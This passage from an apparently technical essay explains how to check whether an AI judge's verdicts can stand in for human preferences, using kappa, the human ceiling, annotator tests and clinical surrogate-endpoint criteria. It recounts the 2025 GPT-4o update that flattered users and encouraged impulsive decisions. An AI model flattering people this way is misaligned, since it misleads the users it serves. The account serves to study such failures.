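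Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such an answer a non-attitude. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given identical exchanges clearly different scores, and counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistent scores, so the counts cannot be used to estimate what share of all ratings reflects no real opinion.

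Purely random answers pull a win rate toward 50 percent, but in a large sample they don't reverse the preference. If 30 percent of customers choose at random and the rest prefer the new answer 60 percent of the time, the observed win rate is 57 percent. Inconsistency that favors one side is more serious. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests, though nobody has yet shown that leaving them out produces better models. A team can measure inconsistency by showing each person a few pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and counting how often they choose the same answer.

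Consistent preferences can also mislead developers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

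OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An AI judge that predicted those users' verdicts perfectly would also have approved the update. It isn't clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI had made several changes and called its explanation an early assessment. It believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no measurements of harm to users. Still, the episode shows that users approved of a model that didn't meet the company's own standard for good behaviour, and that the only warning came from a few people whose impressions OpenAI had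 no formal way to weigh.

That same month, Meta showed that a developer can tune a model directly for votes. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick. That version reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version Meta had released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

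LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd, according to a user whose post appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

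The voters preferred the experimental version, so its rating accurately recorded their preference. But Meta's customers could not use that version, and nobody measured whether its answers were also more useful to people. We therefore can't say that the voters were wrong, only that a developer who optimizes for votes may rise many places on a leaderboard without showing that its model has become more useful.

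However, preference is sometimes exactly what a developer wants to know. If a company is choosing between two greetings for its assistant, and customers like one better, no further fact could prove them wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that many comparisons, especially those between clearly better and clearly worse answers, probably rest on stable preferences. They expect a genuine preference to persist over time, survive rewording, predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes. A developer would also be arrogant to override such preferences merely because it has a different idea of what is good for people.

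The team can settle this by asking whether any later discovery would make it disregard the customers' verdict. Probably nothing would if customers were judging the tone of a greeting. If they were judging refund instructions, however, the team would disregard their verdict on learning that the preferred instructions did not work. It should then also measure whether customers get their refunds, and treat their preference as another surrogate that needs validation.

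### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Once the team has chosen which human verdict the judge will replace, it can compare the judge's verdicts with it. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match. Raw agreement can be high even when the judge has no skill. If people prefer the new answer in 90 percent of pairs, a judge that always picks the new answer agrees with them 90 percent of the time.

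Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement one would expect by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the judge picks the new answer with frequency $j$ and people do so with frequency $h$, and there are no ties, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree with frequency

$$p_e = jh + (1-j)(1-h)$$

For the judge that always picks the new answer, $j$ is 1 and $h$ is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.9 and kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance. When there are more than two raters or some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and is interpreted similarly.

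### The human ceiling

When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70 percent of people prefer one and 30 percent prefer the other. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. This is the highest agreement any judge can reach, known as the human ceiling.

Two randomly chosen people agree even less often. Both pick the popular answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both pick the unpopular one with probability 0.3 × 0.3, which makes 58 percent. In general, if a share $p$ of people prefers the popular answer, the best judge's advantage over a randomly chosen person is

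$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is positive whenever people lean one way without being unanimous. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did in the study by Zheng and colleagues, without understanding anything that people don't. It only has to be good at guessing the popular answer.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people recruited through the website Prolific read pairs of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. Each person judged ten of the 50 pairs. The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, picked the majority's choice in 72 percent of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time.

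Those two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority's choice is easier to match than another individual's. On average, 65 percent of people sided with the majority, so the judge's 72 percent should be compared with that figure. With only 50 pairs, the 72 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points. The study gives some reason to think that, on one topic, the judge was as good as a typical participant at picking the majority's choice, but it doesn't show that the judge was better.

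### The alternative annotator test

The human ceiling makes it hard to name a level of agreement that is good enough, since 70 percent may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Calderon and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing the judge with individual people on the same items. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people and, in most cases, between 50 and 100 items. For the support team it would work as follows:

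1. Three customers and the judge each give a verdict on the same 100 pairs.
2. The team sets one customer aside, say Ana. For each pair, it calculates what share of the other two customers agree with the judge, and what share agree with Ana.
3. The judge earns a point if its share is at least as high as Ana's, and Ana earns a point if hers is at least as high as the judge's. If they are level, both earn a point.
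4. The team averages the points over all the pairs. It then runs a statistical test of whether the judge's average is higher than Ana's minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each of the other customers, and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the customers in this way.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The allowance can decide the result. Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 20 pairs, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The judge scores 0.85 and Ana 0.80. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge beats Ana (p is about 0.006). With no allowance, it doesn't, because a lead of five pairs in 100 could easily be luck. A pass therefore means the judge is good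 enough given its price, and anyone who reports a pass should also report the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. Nearly every model passed on four of the datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench, the source of Zheng and colleagues' figure of over 80 percent agreement. The MT-Bench sample had 120 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 66 percent of the time, GPT-4o matched the majority 68 percent of the time, and GPT-4o failed the test even with the most generous of the suggested allowances. The data were limited, since only about two of the three experts labelled each comparison, and setting one aside often left only one to compare with. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the 80 percent figure as enough to justify replacing human judges.

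The average in step 4, taken over all the people, can also be used to compare judges. Bamberger and colleagues relied on it because each of their participants had judged too few pairs for the individual tests to mean much. Their judge's score of 84 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge gets a point whenever it gives the same answer as the person set aside. A judge that answered by coin toss would have scored about 67 percent, by a rough calculation from their figures.

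The original test works only if the same few people label every item. Omar and colleagues designed a version for the more common case where many people each label a few items. Their version draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by less than 10 percent. Again, about 100 items are often enough.

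Omar and colleagues applied this version to 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 35 percent of combinations, and in 47 percent when each used its best prompting method. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method. One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

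A pass means least for preference labels. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random starts to pass once alpha falls below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall short of 0.2, although MultiPref, which contains preferences between written answers, reached 0.28. In the study of arguments about plastics, alpha was 0.118. When people agree this little, replacing one of them with a judge changes little, mainly because they shared few opinions to begin with.

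### Why agreement can hide the wrong result

Suppose the support team's judge has done well on all these measures, and the team now uses it to compare the new prompt with the old one on 1,000 questions. To check the judge, the team also collects a human verdict on every pair of answers, with no ties.

| | People prefer the new answer | People prefer the old answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the new answer | 420 | 140 | 560 |
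| Judge prefers the old answer | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 420 + 380 = 800 pairs, or 80 percent. Chance agreement is 0.56 × 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.52, or about 0.498, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 0.60. Even with this level of agreement, which would satisfy many teams, the new prompt's win rate is 56 percent in the judge's ratings and 48 percent in people's. If the team relied on the judge, it would adopt a prompt that its customers like slightly less than the old one.

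The table also shows where the error comes from. Let $a$ be the number of pairs on which both prefer the new answer, $b$ the number on which only the judge does, $c$ the number on which only people do, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{judged win rate} - \text{human win rate} = \frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The error in the win rate is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (140 − 60) / 1,000, or eight percentage points. Raw agreement is a poor guide to this error because it depends only on the sum of the two counts, $b + c$. The same rule holds when there are ties, except that a pair counts as half a disagreement if one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner.

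A judge that agrees with people less often can estimate the win rate more accurately. Suppose another judge disagrees with people on 300 of 1,000 pairs, 150 in each direction. Its raw agreement is only 70 percent and its kappa is about 0.40, but the disagreements cancel out, so its win rate is exactly 48 percent, the same as the human one. For the same reason, a judge with low agreement on single answers may still rank systems well.

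Agreement does limit the error in the judged win rate, because that error is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, which can't exceed their sum. With 80 percent agreement, the judged win rate may be up to 20 points too high or too low. A judged win rate of 56 percent guarantees that people prefer the new prompt only if the judge agrees with them on more than 94 percent of pairs. People agree with each other much less often than that in all the preference studies described here.

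The alternative annotator test does not protect against this error. It scores a disagreement the same way whichever system it favours, so a judge can pass while favouring the new prompt, perhaps because the new answers are longer. The team should count disagreements that favour the new prompt separately from those that favour the other, using answers from the two prompts it is comparing.

That takes more labels than the test does. With 100 labelled pairs and the disagreement rates in the table, the estimated error of eight points has a margin of nearly nine points either way, so the team could not be sure that the judge was biased at all. With 400 pairs, the margin is still more than four points.

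## Testing whether the judge captures the whole effect of a change

The support team's judge agreed with customers on 80 percent of the pairs and still picked the wrong prompt. The revision had changed something customers cared about that the judge's verdicts did not reflect. Prentice proposed a test for this kind of failure in 1989, in his criteria for surrogate endpoints. The test needs verdicts from the judge and from people on answers from both prompts, which the team already has.

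### Prentice's criteria

A drug trial tests the null hypothesis that two treatments lead to the same true outcome. Prentice wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for a measurement that could replace the true outcome in that test. His definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022) quote in *Informed decision‐making*, requires a test on the surrogate to find a difference between the treatments if the true outcome differs, and only then. He wrote in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that the surrogate must therefore "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome.

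*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) sets out the four criteria that statisticians usually draw from this idea. In the table, Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, as before. The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "once we know".

| Criterion | In symbols | For the support team |
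|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $S \not\perp Z$ | The new prompt's judged win rate differs from 50 percent |
| The treatment affects the true outcome | $Y \not\perp Z$ | The new prompt's human win rate differs from 50 percent |
| The surrogate is related to the true outcome | $Y \not\perp S$ | Customers tend to prefer the answer that the judge prefers |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect | $Y \perp Z \mid S$ | Once the team knows the judge's verdict, knowing which prompt wrote the answer does not help it predict the customers' verdict |

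The criterion in the last row, called within-change surrogacy above, is the central one. Prentice stated it for events that happen over time, where the rate at which patients suffer the outcome at any moment should depend on the surrogate's history and not on the treatment. A judge gives one verdict per pair, so the simpler form is enough.

Requiring an effect on the true outcome is awkward. Customers preferred the new answer in 48 percent of the team's 1,000 pairs, and chance could explain the difference from 50 percent. Read strictly, the requirement prevents the team from using this revision to validate its judge. It also rules out validating a judge by showing that it correctly finds no difference between two equally good prompts. The team can still test the central criterion, which would have revealed the problem with its judge. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond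 Prognosis*, consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but add that they "have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy".

### Prediction without mediation

The central criterion is easiest to understand when the treatment affects the outcome through the surrogate. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, two otherwise similar patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them took the drug. Buyse and colleagues call such a surrogate perfect because the treatment's entire effect passes through it.

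A judge's verdict doesn't affect customers, so for a judge the criterion is only about prediction. The verdicts can meet it if they reflect every change in the revision that customers care about and weight each quality roughly as customers do.

This also changes the meaning of a common cause. In medicine, a factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome can make the surrogate misleading. Patients in poor general health may do badly on both, so the two can be correlated even if changing one has no effect on the other. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, point out that randomizing the treatment does not remove this problem, because doctors measure the surrogate after treatment begins. With an AI judge, the text of the answers is a common cause of the judge's and the human's verdicts, and the judge works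 only because of this shared cause.

The difficulty of the question also affects both the judge's grades and the customers' grades. Both prompts probably answer easy questions well, so the judge and the customers will both give those answers high grades. The resulting correlation shows that the judge can recognize an easy question, but not that it notices the difference between the prompts. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids the problem.

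### Running the test

For each pair, the team decides at random which answer to call A. It then records whether customers prefer A (Y), whether the judge prefers A (S), and whether the new prompt wrote A (Z), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A logistic regression relates the three:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma Z$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how well the judge's verdict predicts the customers' verdict, and $\gamma$ measures what knowing the prompt adds to that prediction. Prentice's central criterion requires $\gamma$ to be zero. If people and the judge grade answers one at a time, the team can similarly regress the human grade on the judge's grade and the prompt. It should then account for the dependence between two answers to the same question, and check whether the same grade from the judge means something different for each prompt.

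The team can do the test by hand with the 1,000 pairs from the previous section. When the judge prefers the new answer, customers agree in 420 of 560 pairs, or 75 percent. When it prefers the old answer, they agree in 380 of 440, or 86 percent. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the judge fails the criterion. In the regression, for a given verdict from the judge, the odds that customers prefer an answer are about half as high if it came from the new prompt.

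A judge that met the criterion could still give the wrong win rate. Suppose customers agreed with the judge 80 percent of the time whichever answer it chose. The judged win rate of 56 percent would then correspond to a human win rate of 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2, or 53.6 percent. The judge would exaggerate the effect, but the team could correct for this by treating each verdict as an 80 percent chance that customers prefer the chosen answer, without knowing which prompt wrote it. In the real table the human win rate is 48 percent, and no conversion that ignores which prompt wrote the answer can account for the remaining 5.6-point difference.

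A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that the judge captures the whole effect. With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, the 11-point gap would have a margin of error of 15 points. A team that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would then approve this flawed judge about seven times in ten, and it could make a pass even more likely by collecting fewer labels.

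An equivalence test removes that incentive. The team states in advance the largest gap it can accept, called the equivalence margin, and the judge passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. When the judged win rate is near 50 percent, the remaining error in the converted win rate is about half the gap. A team that can accept an error of two points would therefore set a margin of four points.

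With 80 percent agreement and the usual 90 percent interval, the team would need about 1,100 labelled pairs to pass the judge even if the sample showed no gap. For an 80 percent chance of passing a judge whose true gap is zero, it would need about 3,400. But with 3,400 labels the team could measure the human win rate directly to within two points, and would not need the judge. Validating a judge this thoroughly on one revision is worthwhile only if the result carries over to other revisions.

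### The proportion of the effect explained

A judge that misses a tenth of a revision's effect is more useful than one that misses all of it, but both fail Prentice's central criterion. In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a surrogate captures. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* describes the calculation. One regresses the true outcome on the treatment alone, then again with the surrogate added, and compares the treatment's two coefficients:

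$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\gamma_{\text{with surrogate}}}{\gamma_{\text{without surrogate}}}$$

If adding the surrogate removes the treatment's coefficient entirely, the proportion is 1. If adding it changes nothing, the proportion is 0.

Despite its name, the proportion explained can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The team's customers preferred the new answers 48 percent of the time and the old ones 52 percent, an effect of −4 points. With the judge's verdict held fixed, the effect is −11.4 points, so the proportion explained is 1 − 11.4/4, or about −184 percent. If customers had instead preferred the new answers in 52 percent of the pairs, with the same judged win rate and the same agreement, the proportion explained would be 181 percent. Such values arise when the part of the effect that the judge misses has the opposite sign from the part it captures, which is the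 situation the team most needs to detect.

Dividing by the treatment's effect also makes the measure unstable when that effect is small. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses a newer definition, based on average effects, which is undefined when the total effect is zero. The support team's effect of −4 points has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could be zero. The team will usually learn more from $\gamma$ and its confidence interval.

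### Equal and unequal errors

A judge that makes many mistakes can still get the direction of a change right if it makes them equally often on both systems' answers. Schultzberg derives this for judges that pass or fail one answer at a time. His formula compares the judge's verdict with the answer's real quality, and for preference labels the human verdict replaces real quality.

Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of new and old answers that customers would approve. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of approved answers that it passes. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of the remaining answers that it fails. The judge also passes some answers that customers would reject, so its pass rate for either prompt is

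$$\tilde p = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both prompts, subtracting the old pass rate from the new one gives

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The judged effect is the true effect multiplied by a constant. The constant is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that picks at random, so any judge that does better than chance gets the sign right, given enough answers.

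Now let the judge treat the new answers differently, so that $Se_1 = Se_0 + \eta_e$ and $Sp_1 = Sp_0 + \eta_p$. The change in sensitivity affects the share $p_1$ of new answers that customers approve, and the change in specificity affects the rest. The judged effect becomes

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)(p_1 - p_0) + \eta_e\,p_1 - \eta_p(1-p_1)$$

The added terms do not depend on how much better the new answers are, so they can outweigh a small real improvement. In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a revision raises the true pass rate from 63 to 65 percent. The last column shows the result if the judge is three percentage points less sensitive to good answers written in the new style.

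| | True pass rate | Judged, equal errors | Judged, sensitivity 0.87 on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 65.00 | 60.25 | 58.30 |
| Old prompt | 63.00 | 58.55 | 58.55 |
| Difference | +2.00 | +1.70 | −0.25 |

A real gain of two points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. In this example, any loss of sensitivity greater than about 2.6 points makes the gain look like a loss. Schultzberg names one documented cause, the tendency of some models to favour their own writing.

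Collecting more judge verdicts makes the team more likely to reject the better prompt. With 1,000 answers per prompt, each to a different question, the judged effect is negative about 55 percent of the time, so the team would see that it could not tell the prompts apart. With a million answers per prompt, the judged effect is almost always negative, and the team would confidently reject the better prompt.

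Human labels can reveal the problem if the team has enough of them from both prompts to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Measuring the difference in sensitivity to within three points takes nearly 800 approved answers per prompt, which means labelling about 1,200. A team that can only bound the difference in error rates can still calculate a range for the true effect. Schultzberg shows that with a bound of three points, the judged effect of −0.25 is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

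Equal error rates do not guarantee that the judge meets Prentice's central criterion. In the equal-error column, 97.1 percent of the new answers that the judge passes are good, compared with 96.8 percent of the old ones. This difference exists only because more of the new answers are good, but a large enough sample would detect it and the judge would fail the test. Converting verdicts into expected human verdicts, without regard to the prompt, would recover only 1.4 points of the 2.0-point effect. Dividing the judged effect of 1.7 points by the constant, 0.85, recovers all 2.0 points.

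Schultzberg also constructs a case in which the judged and true effects are identical for every change, yet the criterion fails each time because the surrogate is a noisy measurement. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the error rates before rejecting the judge. The support team's judge fails this check too, because it agrees with customers in 88 percent of pairs when they prefer the new answer but only 73 percent when they prefer the old one.

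### The surrogate paradox

Unequal errors can also make a harmful revision look good. Suppose customers' approval falls from 65 to 63 percent, but the judge passes good answers three percentage points more often when they are in the new style. The judge's pass rate then rises by 0.19 points, even though its passes are still positively correlated with customers' approval. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, which the heart drugs in CAST made notorious.

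Shafie Khorassani and colleagues summarize three ways the surrogate paradox can arise, which the statistician Tyler VanderWeele described in 2013. In one, the treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the surrogate. For example, a friendlier prompt might also drop a step that customers need, while the judge's score reflects only the friendliness.

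Confounding can also make a judge's grades misleading. If the team's past answers used headings mostly when the assistant had found the relevant policy, a judge that rewarded headings would have predicted approval well. But a prompt that adds headings to every answer and leaves less room for the policy would raise the grades and lower approval.

A numerical example illustrates VanderWeele's remaining route. Half the team's questions concern deliveries and half are complaints, and the judge gives higher grades to fuller answers. On delivery questions, each extra point on the judge's scale lowers approval by one percentage point, because customers just want a date. On complaints, each extra point raises approval by five percentage points. A new prompt raises the average grade by two points on delivery questions and lowers it by one point on complaints.

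The grade rises by half a point overall, and higher grades go with higher approval on average. Yet approval falls by two points on one half of the questions and by five on the other. The prompt raised the grade on questions where fuller answers lowered approval. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) confirms that the paradox can occur even when the treatment's average causal effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome are both positive. It proposes conditions that exclude the paradox and that researchers can test on observed data.

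*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns VanderWeele's routes into questions for researchers to ask before they rely on a surrogate. For the support team, they would be:

- Could the revision affect customers in a way that the judge can't detect?
- Could the judge's grades have tracked approval only because both followed something else?
- Could the revision raise grades on one kind of question, while grades predict approval on another?

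Answering "probably not" to all three questions is a subjective judgment, but the questions require no labels and help the team decide where to look first.

Buyse and colleagues describe a further complication that arises when people act on the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger follow-up treatment to patients whose tumours have not disappeared, so a drug that clears fewer tumours can lead to the same survival as one that clears more. The same problem arises when a support team passes low-scoring replies to a human agent. More customers reach an agent under the prompt whose replies the judge scores lower, and those customers may leave just as satisfied.

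Some statisticians prefer a causal definition to Prentice's. Weir and Taylor describe principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. It groups patients by the values the surrogate would take under each of the two treatments. If the surrogate is valid, patients whose surrogate value would be the same under both treatments should also have the same average true outcome under both. But each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one treatment, so nobody observes both values. *Hard, harder, hardest* discusses how far this hampers the search for surrogates.

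Most of that difficulty disappears with an AI judge, because the team can run both prompts on the same question and have the judge grade both answers. The team can then show customers the pairs that the judge calls ties. If customers prefer the old answer in 40 of 60 such pairs, the revision has probably made something worse that the judge misses, because a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 70 tries.

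### When a model predicts how people will respond

An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ask when a language model's predictions could replace the users' responses. Their model predicts a person's response to each version rather than picking the better version, but its predictions are surrogates in the same sense as a judge's verdicts.

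If the predictions had exactly the same distribution as people's responses, any ordinary analysis would work. Persson and colleagues consider that unrealistic and replace it with two weaker conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's central criterion, conditional on background facts $X$ about the user or the product: $Y \perp Z \mid X, S$. Comparability requires the relationship between predictions and human responses to be the same in the new experiment as in the human data used to learn it. The new predictions must also fall within the range those data cover.

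Given both conditions, the researchers use the human data to learn the average human response for each prediction,

$$\mu(x,s) = E[Y \mid X=x,\, S=s]$$

Applying $\mu$ to the predictions for each version and taking the difference between the two averages gives the human effect. The predictions may be too high, too low or on a different scale, because $\mu$ corrects for this.

A language model can give a different prediction each time, and this randomness weakens the surrogate. When the relationship is linear, Persson and colleagues show that noise shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

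$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the signal}}{\text{variance of the signal} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

Averaging $K$ predictions divides the noise variance by $K$ and brings $R$ closer to 1. A team can do the same with a judge by averaging several of its verdicts on each answer.

Researchers can test surrogacy using past experiments. They learn $\mu$ from part of the human data, apply it to the rest, and test whether the average error is zero for each version. An average error clearly different from zero means surrogacy fails or the method of learning $\mu$ is inadequate. Persson and colleagues call this a falsification test, because passing it does not establish surrogacy for a treatment nobody has tried.

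Persson and colleagues applied the method to the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of 32,487 headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They chose 417 experiments in which one of the two headlines was phrased as a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted the share of readers who would click on each headline, and they averaged ten predictions per headline. The model did not seem to have memorized the headlines. When given the first four words of 300 of them, it never came close to reproducing the rest.

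Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate among real readers by 0.116 percentage points. The table compares this effect with the model's estimates. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and can fit a curved relationship, which linear calibration can't.

| Estimate | Effect on click rate, percentage points | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
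|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% | |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap and linear calibration does not. The first claim overstates the result, because the flexible estimates still miss about a third of the human effect. Chance could explain the remaining gap, but that is only weak evidence that the gap is closed, as a non-significant result in Prentice's test would be. The boosted-tree estimate was also closer to the human effect with five predictions per headline (about −0.10) than with ten, which suggests that chance considerably affects these figures.

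The falsification test gave a similar result. Persson and colleagues calibrated on the earliest 80 percent of the question-headline experiments and checked the results on the latest 20 percent. The average error was 3.8 standard errors from zero for linear calibration, and 1.6 and 1.4 for the flexible methods. But they averaged over both kinds of headline together, and they acknowledge that the test checks the overall click rate, not the difference between headlines. A calibration that overestimated clicks on questions and underestimated them on other headlines could pass and still get the effect wrong.

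They also derived a limit on how wrong the estimate could be when new predictions fall outside the range of the old ones. The actual error for the later headlines was tiny, but the limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because a click rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

Raw predictions can also overstate effects. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system and some without. They asked three models to predict each rating and analysed the predictions the same way as the human ratings. The label shifted ratings significantly in people and in all three models. On a standard measure of effect size, its effect was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.168 for the small model Llama 3.2. A correction learned for one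 model may therefore be badly wrong for another, so a team that replaces its judge should test the new one.

Headlines are also an unusually favourable case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that the treatments were short texts of the same kind, the outcome was a simple click, and language models have read a great deal about what makes headlines engaging. Surrogacy is harder to defend for changes to a layout, an algorithm or a price. Persson and colleagues expect it to be most plausible when developers have trained the model on past experiments, with the treatments recorded, and the new treatment resembles the old ones.

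They argue more broadly that an experiment on people gives the right answer by design, while an experiment on a model gives it only by assumption. Researchers can check that assumption for changes they have already tested with people, but not for new kinds of change, where getting an answer without asking people would be most useful. If the support team has only ever revised the wording of replies, it can use its labels to check whether the judge captures the effects of new wording, but not to learn what the judge will miss when the assistant starts issuing refunds.

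## Testing whether judged effects predict human effects across many changes

Testing a judge on one revision can't show whether it will also predict people's verdicts on later ones. Single medical trials have the same limit. Younes, Claude and Paoletti (2021), in *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*, explain that one trial can show whether patients with better surrogate values also have better final outcomes, but researchers have to compare several trials to learn whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

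### One point for each trial

Daniels and Hughes published a method for this in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published another in 2000. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. They plot the trial as a single point, with the first effect on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, and fit a line through all the points. The support team can do the same with its past revisions. Suppose it has eight, with these effects in percentage points above or below a 50 percent win rate:

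| Revision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged effect | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +10 |
| Human effect | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +5 |

The best-fitting line is human effect = −1 + 0.5 × judged effect. Its R-squared (R²) is 0.84, so the line accounts for 84 percent of the variation in the human effects. Medical researchers call this figure the trial-level R², and for an AI judge it is the cross-change R².

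R² measures only how closely the points follow a line. If every human effect in the table were five points lower, R² would still be 0.84, although customers would not have preferred the new answers in any of the eight revisions. The model that Daniels and Hughes proposed therefore has three parameters. If $\gamma_i$ is the true effect on the surrogate in trial $i$ and $\theta_i$ the true effect on the outcome, then

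$$\theta_i \mid \gamma_i \sim N(\alpha + \beta\gamma_i,\ \tau^2)$$

The effects on the outcome scatter around a line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the scatter. Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* that a perfect surrogate has an intercept of zero, a slope other than zero and no scatter. They call it an open question how far a surrogate may depart from this and still be acceptable. The support team's intercept of −1 means that customers slightly dislike a revision that the judge scores as neutral. The line predicts a benefit only when the judged effect exceeds two points.

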